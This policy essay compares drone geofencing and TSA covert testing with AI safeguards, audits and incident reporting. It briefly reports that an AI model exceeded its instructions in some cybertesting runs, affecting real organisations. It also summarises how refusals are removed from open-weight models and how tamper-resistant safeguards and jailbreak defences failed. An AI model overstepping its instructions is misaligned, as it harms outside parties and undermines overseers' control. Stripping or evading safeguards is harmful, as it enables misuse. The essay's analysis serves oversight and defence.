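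Someone has to be close enough to receive a drone's Remote ID signal. One supplier of receivers puts the range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. The United States has no single network of receivers. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so an operator may have left before an officer arrives. In April 2025, only half of the drones on the FAA's commercial register and 31% of recreational ones had Remote ID.

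GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that state and local police also knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system for looking up registrations, and in March it showed police at a conference how to use an app for this. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still lists its related recommendation as open.

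Before flying near an airport, a drone operator needs *airspace authorisation*, which an automated system called LAANC can grant within seconds. It granted 688,716 approvals in the first 11 months of 2025. LAANC can't stop an operator from taking off without approval. ASSURE's researchers matched LAANC approvals to 53% of the flights they detected near the airport at Daytona Beach, 32% at Terre Haute and 19% at Columbus, Indiana. Some of the unmatched flights may have had a different kind of permission that the researchers couldn't see.

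Only a few of these measures can keep a drone out of forbidden airspace:

| Measure | Can it stop the flight? | Can it help find the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| **Registration** | No | Yes, if somebody recovers the drone |
| **Remote ID** | No | Yes, if the signal is on and a receiver is in range |
| **Airspace authorisation** | No | Only an operator who asked for permission |
| **Geofence that blocks** | Yes, unless the owner alters the software | No |
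| **Geofence that warns** | Only if the operator takes notice | No |
| **Jamming or taking control** | Yes, once the drone is in the air | Sometimes |

The last measure is mostly for governments. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) describes a process that US agencies set up in November to decide when they can safely disable or take over a drone near other air traffic.

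### DJI replaces blocks with warnings

*Geofencing* is software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map and keeps the drone out of forbidden airspace. The most important geofence belonged to DJI, a Chinese manufacturer. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* summarises a later ASSURE report, in which DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected. The researchers relied on Remote ID broadcasts, so they would have missed drones that weren't broadcasting.

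DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, although no law required them, and added more after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. That year a US senator proposed making geofencing compulsory, but his bill stalled (Leswing, 2015). Operators with permission to fly in a blocked area had to ask DJI to unlock it.

DJI then turned the no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the app displays an alert and the operator can carry on. DJI (2025) gives the dates for Europe and the United States, and DJI (2025) those for the rest of the world:

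| When | Where |
|---|---|
| **January 2024** | The UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany |
| **June 2024** | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| **January 2025** | The remaining EU countries, and the United States from 13 January |
| **From 17 November 2025** | Everywhere else, with farming drones following from December |
| **Early 2026** | DJI planned to close its unlocking service |

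DJI gave several reasons for the change. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had chosen Remote ID and LAANC over compulsory geofencing. DJI's maps didn't always match the FAA's. A pilot with instant approval from LAANC still had to wait for DJI's staff to review an unlocking request, which could delay a rescue team. DJI denied that US politics played any part, and said there had been no evidence of increased risk in Europe.

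Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. He said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety", and worried most about operators who know little about airspace. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), which quotes him, adds that operators can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams. For those drones, the change removed the block and left no reliable way to find the operator. ASSURE's researchers detected one of them, the Mini 4 Pro, more often than any other model in 2025.

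DJI also argued that its system had always been for education, not enforcement, which is hard to accept because the software kept a drone on the ground until DJI issued a licence. The complaint about delays is much stronger, but DJI could have dealt with it by letting a LAANC approval unlock the drone automatically. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had already recommended linking the two systems, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. They also found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it restricted them, which is a reason to doubt that warnings can replace the blocks.

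A geofence was never much of an obstacle to a determined owner. *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, from the US Air Force Office of Special Investigations, describes a man who flew a drone over a space base in California. Investigators found messages on his devices about software hacks for drone altitude limits, and he went to jail for four months. A block best protects careless operators, because most of them would not look for a hack.

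### Incidents since the change

The best-known collision happened on 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, so it can't be blamed on the new policy. A small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The operator's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and it had failed, according to NBC Los Angeles. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025) reported that he pleaded guilty and received 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention. If his lawyers were right, the case is evidence that DJI's blocks had gaps before the company removed them.

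Reports of drones near US airports rose 11%, from 1,674 in 2024 to 1,859 in 2025, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026). Legal flying also grew, with LAANC approvals up about 9%, so the increase in sightings may mostly reflect more drones.

Reported drone sightings near airports fell 10% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, from 1,023 to 919. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, compares 320 reports in January to March 2026 with 601 in April to June, but people fly drones more in warm weather, so it is fairer to compare the same months of different years. The total for the first half of 2025 includes 406 reports for the first quarter, calculated by subtracting the other three quarters from the year's total.

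Pilots often cannot tell what they saw. In June 2026 the crew of a JetBlue flight reported hitting a drone near New York, but inspectors found no damage. The FAA found no evidence of a drone after a report from Newark the same week. Another report put a drone at 16,000 feet, 40 times the normal legal limit. The FAA counts at least 17 confirmed or probable drone collisions between 2017 and April 2026, too few to show a trend.

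The rise was sharper in Germany, where the 15 international airports reported 166 drones in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier, according to *Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026). But DJI had removed its German blocks two years before, and more people were probably watching for drones after scares closed several European airports in autumn 2025.

The wildfire figures look worst. The U.S. Forest Service (2026) counted 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, more than the 125 it gives for a seven-year period. But 184 of the 218 came from two Los Angeles fires that started on 7 January, before the change, and burned until the end of the month. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports a lower count from the National Interagency Fire Center, with 53 incursions in 2025 and 19 by 20 July 2026.

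ASSURE's researchers had predicted that removing the blocks would probably lead to more incursions. The data so far neither confirm this nor rule out a modest increase. Remote ID records from the same places before and after January 2025 would be better evidence than sightings, but the nearest comparison uses different places. In 2023 and 2024, about 62% of the position signals from mapped airspace near the three airports came from above the height the FAA approves automatically there. In the 2025 data, the figure was 58%. Many drones were therefore flying too high, or under special permission, while DJI's blocks were still in force.

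### Why a downloaded model is harder to control

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is like a drone whose owner can rewrite the software, switch off the broadcast and make as many copies as they like.

Users can remove an open model's safeguards because its refusals are stored in the same weights that they now hold. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in their internal calculations, a pattern of numbers that was present when a model was about to refuse. Erasing that direction stopped most refusals and did little harm to the models' other abilities. Some models refuse little even without this change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky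 biology tasks it was set.

A developer cannot monitor a released model when someone runs it on a computer with no internet connection. The developer then has no requests to classify, no account to ban and no records to give the police. A licence that forbids misuse, like a drone's registration number, is useful only after somebody has found the culprit.

A developer cannot withdraw model weights once other people have copies. DJI could change the rules on drones it had sold years earlier, as soon as the owner connected the app and accepted the update. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can also keep using that version.

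Most people who use the largest released models will pay a hosting company to run them, because a one-terabyte model needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The hosting company can still verify customers and screen requests, as a developer does when it hasn't released its model. This doesn't help with smaller models that run on a good desktop computer, and an attacker can choose a host that skips these checks.

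### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured as the number of months before an open-weight model matches a leading closed model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates this lag for general ability and for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

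| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, earlier estimate** | General | 3 on average |
| **Epoch AI, since January 2026** | General | 4 on average |
| **Epoch AI, 16 October 2026** | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| **AISI, summer 2026** | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

The two cybersecurity estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between summer and October. By both estimates, the gap is a matter of months.

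### What a few months are worth

Restricting a closed model keeps a capability from the public until an open model catches up. If the usual cybersecurity lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November. Mythos Preview may have been further ahead than most new models, in which case an open model would have taken longer to match it. Restricting a model may itself lengthen the lag, because competitors have less chance to train their own models on its answers.

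The time helps only if defenders use it. For example, if a software project has 300 known flaws and its volunteers repair 50 a month, they need six months' notice to repair them all. With four months' notice, 100 flaws would remain for attackers to find.

A flaw can remain dangerous for a while after it is repaired. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model, had done this with the Firefox web browser. It produced working attacks on six releases, which cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Software makers therefore need to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, as well as find flaws sooner.

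A delay of a few months helps much less in biology. A company can send a software update to millions of computers overnight, but developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes far longer than a few months. For biological weapons, holding back one closed model provides only a short delay unless developers of open models also hold back.

### The argument over open release

There are good reasons to support open release. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate more easily. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and researchers can study how the model works inside. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder, and no company or government can take them away. Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 would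 have kept access to an open model. Honest security researchers who can't get into a trusted access programme could use one too.

The case against releasing open weights is that the release can't be undone. If a developer underestimates what a closed model can do, it can add a classifier or shut the model down, but it can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had narrowed and, according to The Decoder, warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare.

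Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new release with. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much more harm people could do with the model than with tools they already have, such as search engines and existing models. That July, the US government's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, because it found too little evidence of added danger.

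Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but applied repeatedly it can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, that ends with a very dangerous model available to everyone. The test also makes the first release of a new capability far more important than later ones. If no open model can yet guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the first developer to release one that can bears most of the responsibility, and competitors that follow can truthfully say they added little risk.

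For models without dangerous abilities, the benefits clearly justify open release. For the others, a developer should at least wait until defenders have had time to act, and should test the model as an attacker would use it. OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training the larger one to be as harmful as it could in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

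### Safeguards that survive modification

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that a user can't remove. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining.

Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested TAR and a similar method, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. In some cases, shuffling the order of the training examples was enough. The original tests had measured resistance to particular attacks, but somebody who owns the weights can keep trying others in private.

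Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood.

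That is still a modest computational obstacle. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes roughly nine hours on one high-end chip, and a well-funded attacker could keep training for weeks. Collecting the right text and knowing which parts to trust would probably be harder, and an amateur may be unable to do either.

Filtering has two other weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its training data left out. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A model can write good software without training data on how to enhance a virus, but it can't find and repair security flaws without learning most of what an attacker needs to know.

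## Testing the defences and learning from incidents

TAR's safeguards for open models passed their designers' tests but failed when other researchers varied the attack. Aviation authorities try to find security weaknesses before attackers do, by inspecting, auditing and sending in officials who pose as attackers.

### Inspections, audits and covert tests

ICAO requires every State to check the quality of its own aviation security. An *inspection* checks whether an airport or airline follows particular rules, and an *audit* covers everything it is supposed to do. In a *covert test*, officials imitate an attack without warning the staff, for example by carrying a dummy bomb to a checkpoint.

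An inspector can confirm that a checkpoint has the right machines and trained staff without learning whether they would detect a bomb. TSA's badge inspections had the same weakness. A covert test measures the outcome directly but gives less information about the cause of a failure, so someone still has to work out whether the scanner, the procedure or the person was at fault.

ICAO has also audited countries' aviation security since 2002. Its auditors look at a country's laws, its regulator and how it corrects problems, and they visit an airport to see the measures in use. ICAO tells its other members about any significant security concern the auditors find, but it doesn't publish the detailed results. It does publish each country's safety audit scores on its website.

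### The 2015 checkpoint tests

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, and that the government had moved the TSA's acting head to another job. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), a post on a security researcher's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the story. Officials confirmed the numbers to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

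Roth (2015), in *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee, said the tests covered eight airports, though press reports had mentioned dozens. The airports varied in size, and some used private screeners. He couldn't discuss the results in public because they were secret, but he called them "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport. His auditors had found faults in equipment, procedures and human judgement.

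TSA had defended its results in earlier tests by saying that its testers were unrealistically good. John Pistole, then head of TSA, told Congress in 2013 that they were "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the procedures were, according to Good Morning America. That defence doesn't apply to the 2015 tests, because Roth's testers were ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training.

Seventy tests is a small sample. If they were a random sample of such attempts, the true detection rate would probably be between 1% and 12%, and even 12% would be very poor.

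This doesn't mean that 96% of real attacks would succeed, because an attacker also has to build a working bomb and avoid informers, and he may need help. If screeners catch one attacker in 20, a plot that needs four people to get through has a 19% chance of losing at least one.

Screeners are probably better at finding a pistol left in a handbag than a dummy bomb that somebody has hidden, so they probably don't miss 96% of all weapons. TSA found 2,653 guns at checkpoints in 2015, most of which their owners had probably forgotten. If screeners had found only one gun in 20, passengers would have carried about 53,000 to checkpoints that year and got about 50,000 of them through, which seems unlikely.

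### Other published results

A failure rate is most useful when officials repeat the same test and compare the results. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for the US tests, because the government publishes few numbers and most of the known ones were leaked.

| Test | Sample | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to secured areas, reported 2012** | Not published | People without clearance could reach aircraft and checked bags unaccompanied |
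| **Checked baggage, 2014** | Not published | No improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending |
| **Checkpoints, 2015** | 70 | 67 failures (leaked) |
| **Minneapolis checkpoint, 2017** | 18 | 17 failures (leaked) |
| **Checkpoints in several cities, 2017** | Not published | About 80% failures (leaked) |

The last figure is especially weak. ABC News asked a source whether the rate was 80%, and the source replied that this was in the ballpark. The apparent improvement since 2015 might be real, or the testers might have used items that were easier to detect.

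The 2012 result is much less famous than the checkpoint tests, but it matters more for controlling workers' access. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

An organisation can find a weakness through testing and still not fix it. In 2014 the inspector general's auditors found that TSA had no process for working out why baggage equipment had failed a test. TSA later set up a formal system for dealing with weaknesses revealed by its own covert tests. GAO reported in 2019 that, as of September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses entered into the system.

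### Open accident reports and secret security findings

BEA published its report on the Germanwings crash, so anyone can read how the cockpit door worked and what the co-pilot's doctors knew. Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, lawyers can't use the official investigators' report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

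Pilots also report their own mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, which removes the names and shares the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes. It exists because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it, and they will keep quiet if speaking up could end their career.

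Security officials have a good reason to be more secretive. A report that names an unguarded door helps an attacker until the door is fixed, which may take months. But secrecy also means that another airport with the same kind of door may never hear of the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are protecting security or avoiding embarrassment. In 2015 Roth published an audit of computer security at New York's JFK airport under protest, because TSA had blacked out passages that he thought were harmless. Staff who speak up also take a risk. Roth (2015), in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*, told senators that people saw whistleblowing in the federal government as hazardous.

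Openness has drawbacks too. BEA's report explains how a pilot can keep his colleagues out of the cockpit, and protection from punishment sometimes spares someone careless. Software researchers have a reasonable compromise, which is to tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish it later, often after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Aviation officials could similarly publish the number of tests and the type of failure once they had fixed the weakness.

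Some AI organisations already report security failures more openly than TSA does. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

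The UK's AI Security Institute published an unflattering result from its own testing. In nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which it no longer does as standard practice.

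A developer that searches its records for misuse could miss cases if the search leaves out some records, as Anthropic's first search for incidents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. It found a fourth while collecting records for METR, in a set that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

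### Red-teaming Claude Fable 5

*Red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, is the closest AI equivalent of a covert test. The US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on red-teaming before the launch of Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

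In one internal test, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to complete a short hacking task over 400 turns, starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

The best-known result, no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public bounty scheme, offers only limited reassurance. If testers find such jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a rate of about one every 333 hours. At that rate, a criminal group that spent 10,000 hours would expect to find about 30. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too short to show that.

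Much of the June dispute over the bypass that Amazon's researchers found was about what should count as failure. Anthropic had said at the launch that it was probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that they could be caught. It argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. The government didn't publish a standard of its own, whereas TSA had set a 5% limit for badges before counting began.

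Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it unlock?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on the third, since it seems to have needed little skill. A shared scale would shorten such arguments, but the companies still have to say which score would make them withdraw a model. Because they are also writing the scale by which others will judge them, governments and independent researchers should help set that score.

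### What METR could check

METR also reviews Anthropic's own risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The review doesn't cover misuse by people, so it isn't evidence about vetting or jailbreaks, but it is a good example of what an outsider can and can't establish.

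The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, but it made no cuts, and they didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic has since loosened the terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six people and can publish without a veto.

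Anthropic can still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say how much was missing, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

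*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

A lack of power to give orders is probably a smaller problem than a lack of access to evidence. Roth couldn't order TSA to do anything either, and TSA at first rejected most of his office's 17 recommendations about its PreCheck programme for trusted passengers, but it later accepted many of them. Roth's influence came from seeing the evidence and reporting to Congress. In 2015 he was alarmed when government lawyers decided that the agencies under audit could withhold some records, and he called this an inherent conflict of interest. His auditors had waited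 18 months for permission to compare airport workers' records with the government's terrorism database. Congress strengthened inspectors' right to records in 2016. METR has no such legal right, so Gyges is correct on this point.

### Audits and incident reports by law

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for AI companies. At the first, which they describe as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more access to confidential information and examine the whole organisation. They recommend this level soon for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

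The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at an AI company. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one. A separate body would audit the auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would probably do the audits, including METR, so they have a stake in the proposal. The separate body would be a useful check on that, provided the auditors don't control it.

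An audit may come months after something has gone wrong. Ortega proposes a law for reporting incidents as they happen, partly modelled on how the United States deals with air accidents. It would have three stages:

1. **Before release**, the developer writes a *national security case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Anything that later weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody has been hurt.
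2. **Within 24 hours** of discovering an incident, the developer tells a government agency, which can coordinate an emergency response.
3. **Afterwards**, the agency investigates, with access to the model and documents, and can require every relevant developer to make the same improvements.

The definition of an incident is the cleverest part, because it covers near misses and doesn't depend on a predefined list of disasters. Companies could adopt it fairly easily. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already relies on eight numbered claims.

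But the developer would write the claims, so what it had to report would depend on its own wording. The Amazon bypass would have counted as an incident if Anthropic had claimed that Fable 5's classifiers block all code for exploiting software flaws, but might not have if it had claimed only that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere. The agency should therefore approve the claims before release.

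Ortega also limits his proposal to models that are open to the public. The forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 were using a restricted model, so the proposal might not have covered their access either. Any developer with a trusted access programme should have to report such a breach.

Aviation also suggests separating investigation from rule-making. In the United States, one agency investigates accidents and recommends improvements, and another, the FAA, makes the rules, so the investigators can criticise the FAA. Ortega gives both jobs to a single agency, which would sometimes have to investigate its own mistakes.

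### A test plan for an access programme

A developer can test whether its access programme works before any law requires it to. The plan below is a suggestion for a programme with a few hundred approved organisations. The developer should set the limits that define failure before testing starts, so that nobody can dispute them afterwards.

| Test | Method | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|---|
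| **False applications** | Outside testers submit 60 applications from sham firms over a year | Any approval for a high-risk tier |
| **Expired credentials** | Software tries expired and cancelled keys and logins every day, by every route, including suppliers' systems | Any answer from the restricted model |
| **Unreturned access** | An auditor compares the staff lists of 50 randomly chosen customers with their active accounts | Any account still active a week after its owner left |
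| **Time to revoke** | A cooperating customer reports a test key stolen, at random times including nights and holidays | Any request that succeeds more than an hour after the report |
| **Wrongly refused applicants** | New reviewers reconsider 100 randomly chosen refusals without seeing the first reviewer's reasons | More than five reversals, or any applicant who had no way to appeal |

If reviewers reject all 60 false applications in a test, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 such applications would succeed. With only ten applications, a programme that approves one sham firm in five would still have an 11% chance of rejecting them all. Testers should use real registered companies and volunteers' genuine documents, because forging a passport is a crime even for a test. They should also imitate attackers of different abilities, or the developer could dismiss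 the results as the work of "super terrorists". Only a few people at the company should know about the test.

Testing whether expired credentials still work costs almost nothing, so there is no reason to accept any failures. The tests should also include credentials that are valid only for a different area, because the person who helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview had genuine access to something else.

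A reverse audit checks for unreturned access. The auditor should get the staff list from the customer's payroll department if possible, because an administrator who forgot to remove an account may also have forgotten that the person left.

Testers should measure how long it takes to revoke a stolen key, from the customer's first report of the theft to the last request that succeeds. Cancelling the key may block new requests without stopping a long task that the thief has already started, so the testers should have one running when the key is cancelled. They should separately time a case in which nobody reports the theft and the developer has to notice it.

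Testers can also measure how often a programme wrongly refuses applicants. Without this test, a programme could pass the first one by refusing everybody. The testers can also mix well-qualified honest firms in with the sham ones, so that reviewers can't do well just by being suspicious.

The developer should publish the number of tests and failures after repairing each weakness, and then repeat the same tests. A reviewer who approves a sham firm by mistake should get the kind of protection a pilot gets for reporting an error. If the developer punishes the reviewer, colleagues will start refusing any applicant they haven't heard of, including honest newcomers.
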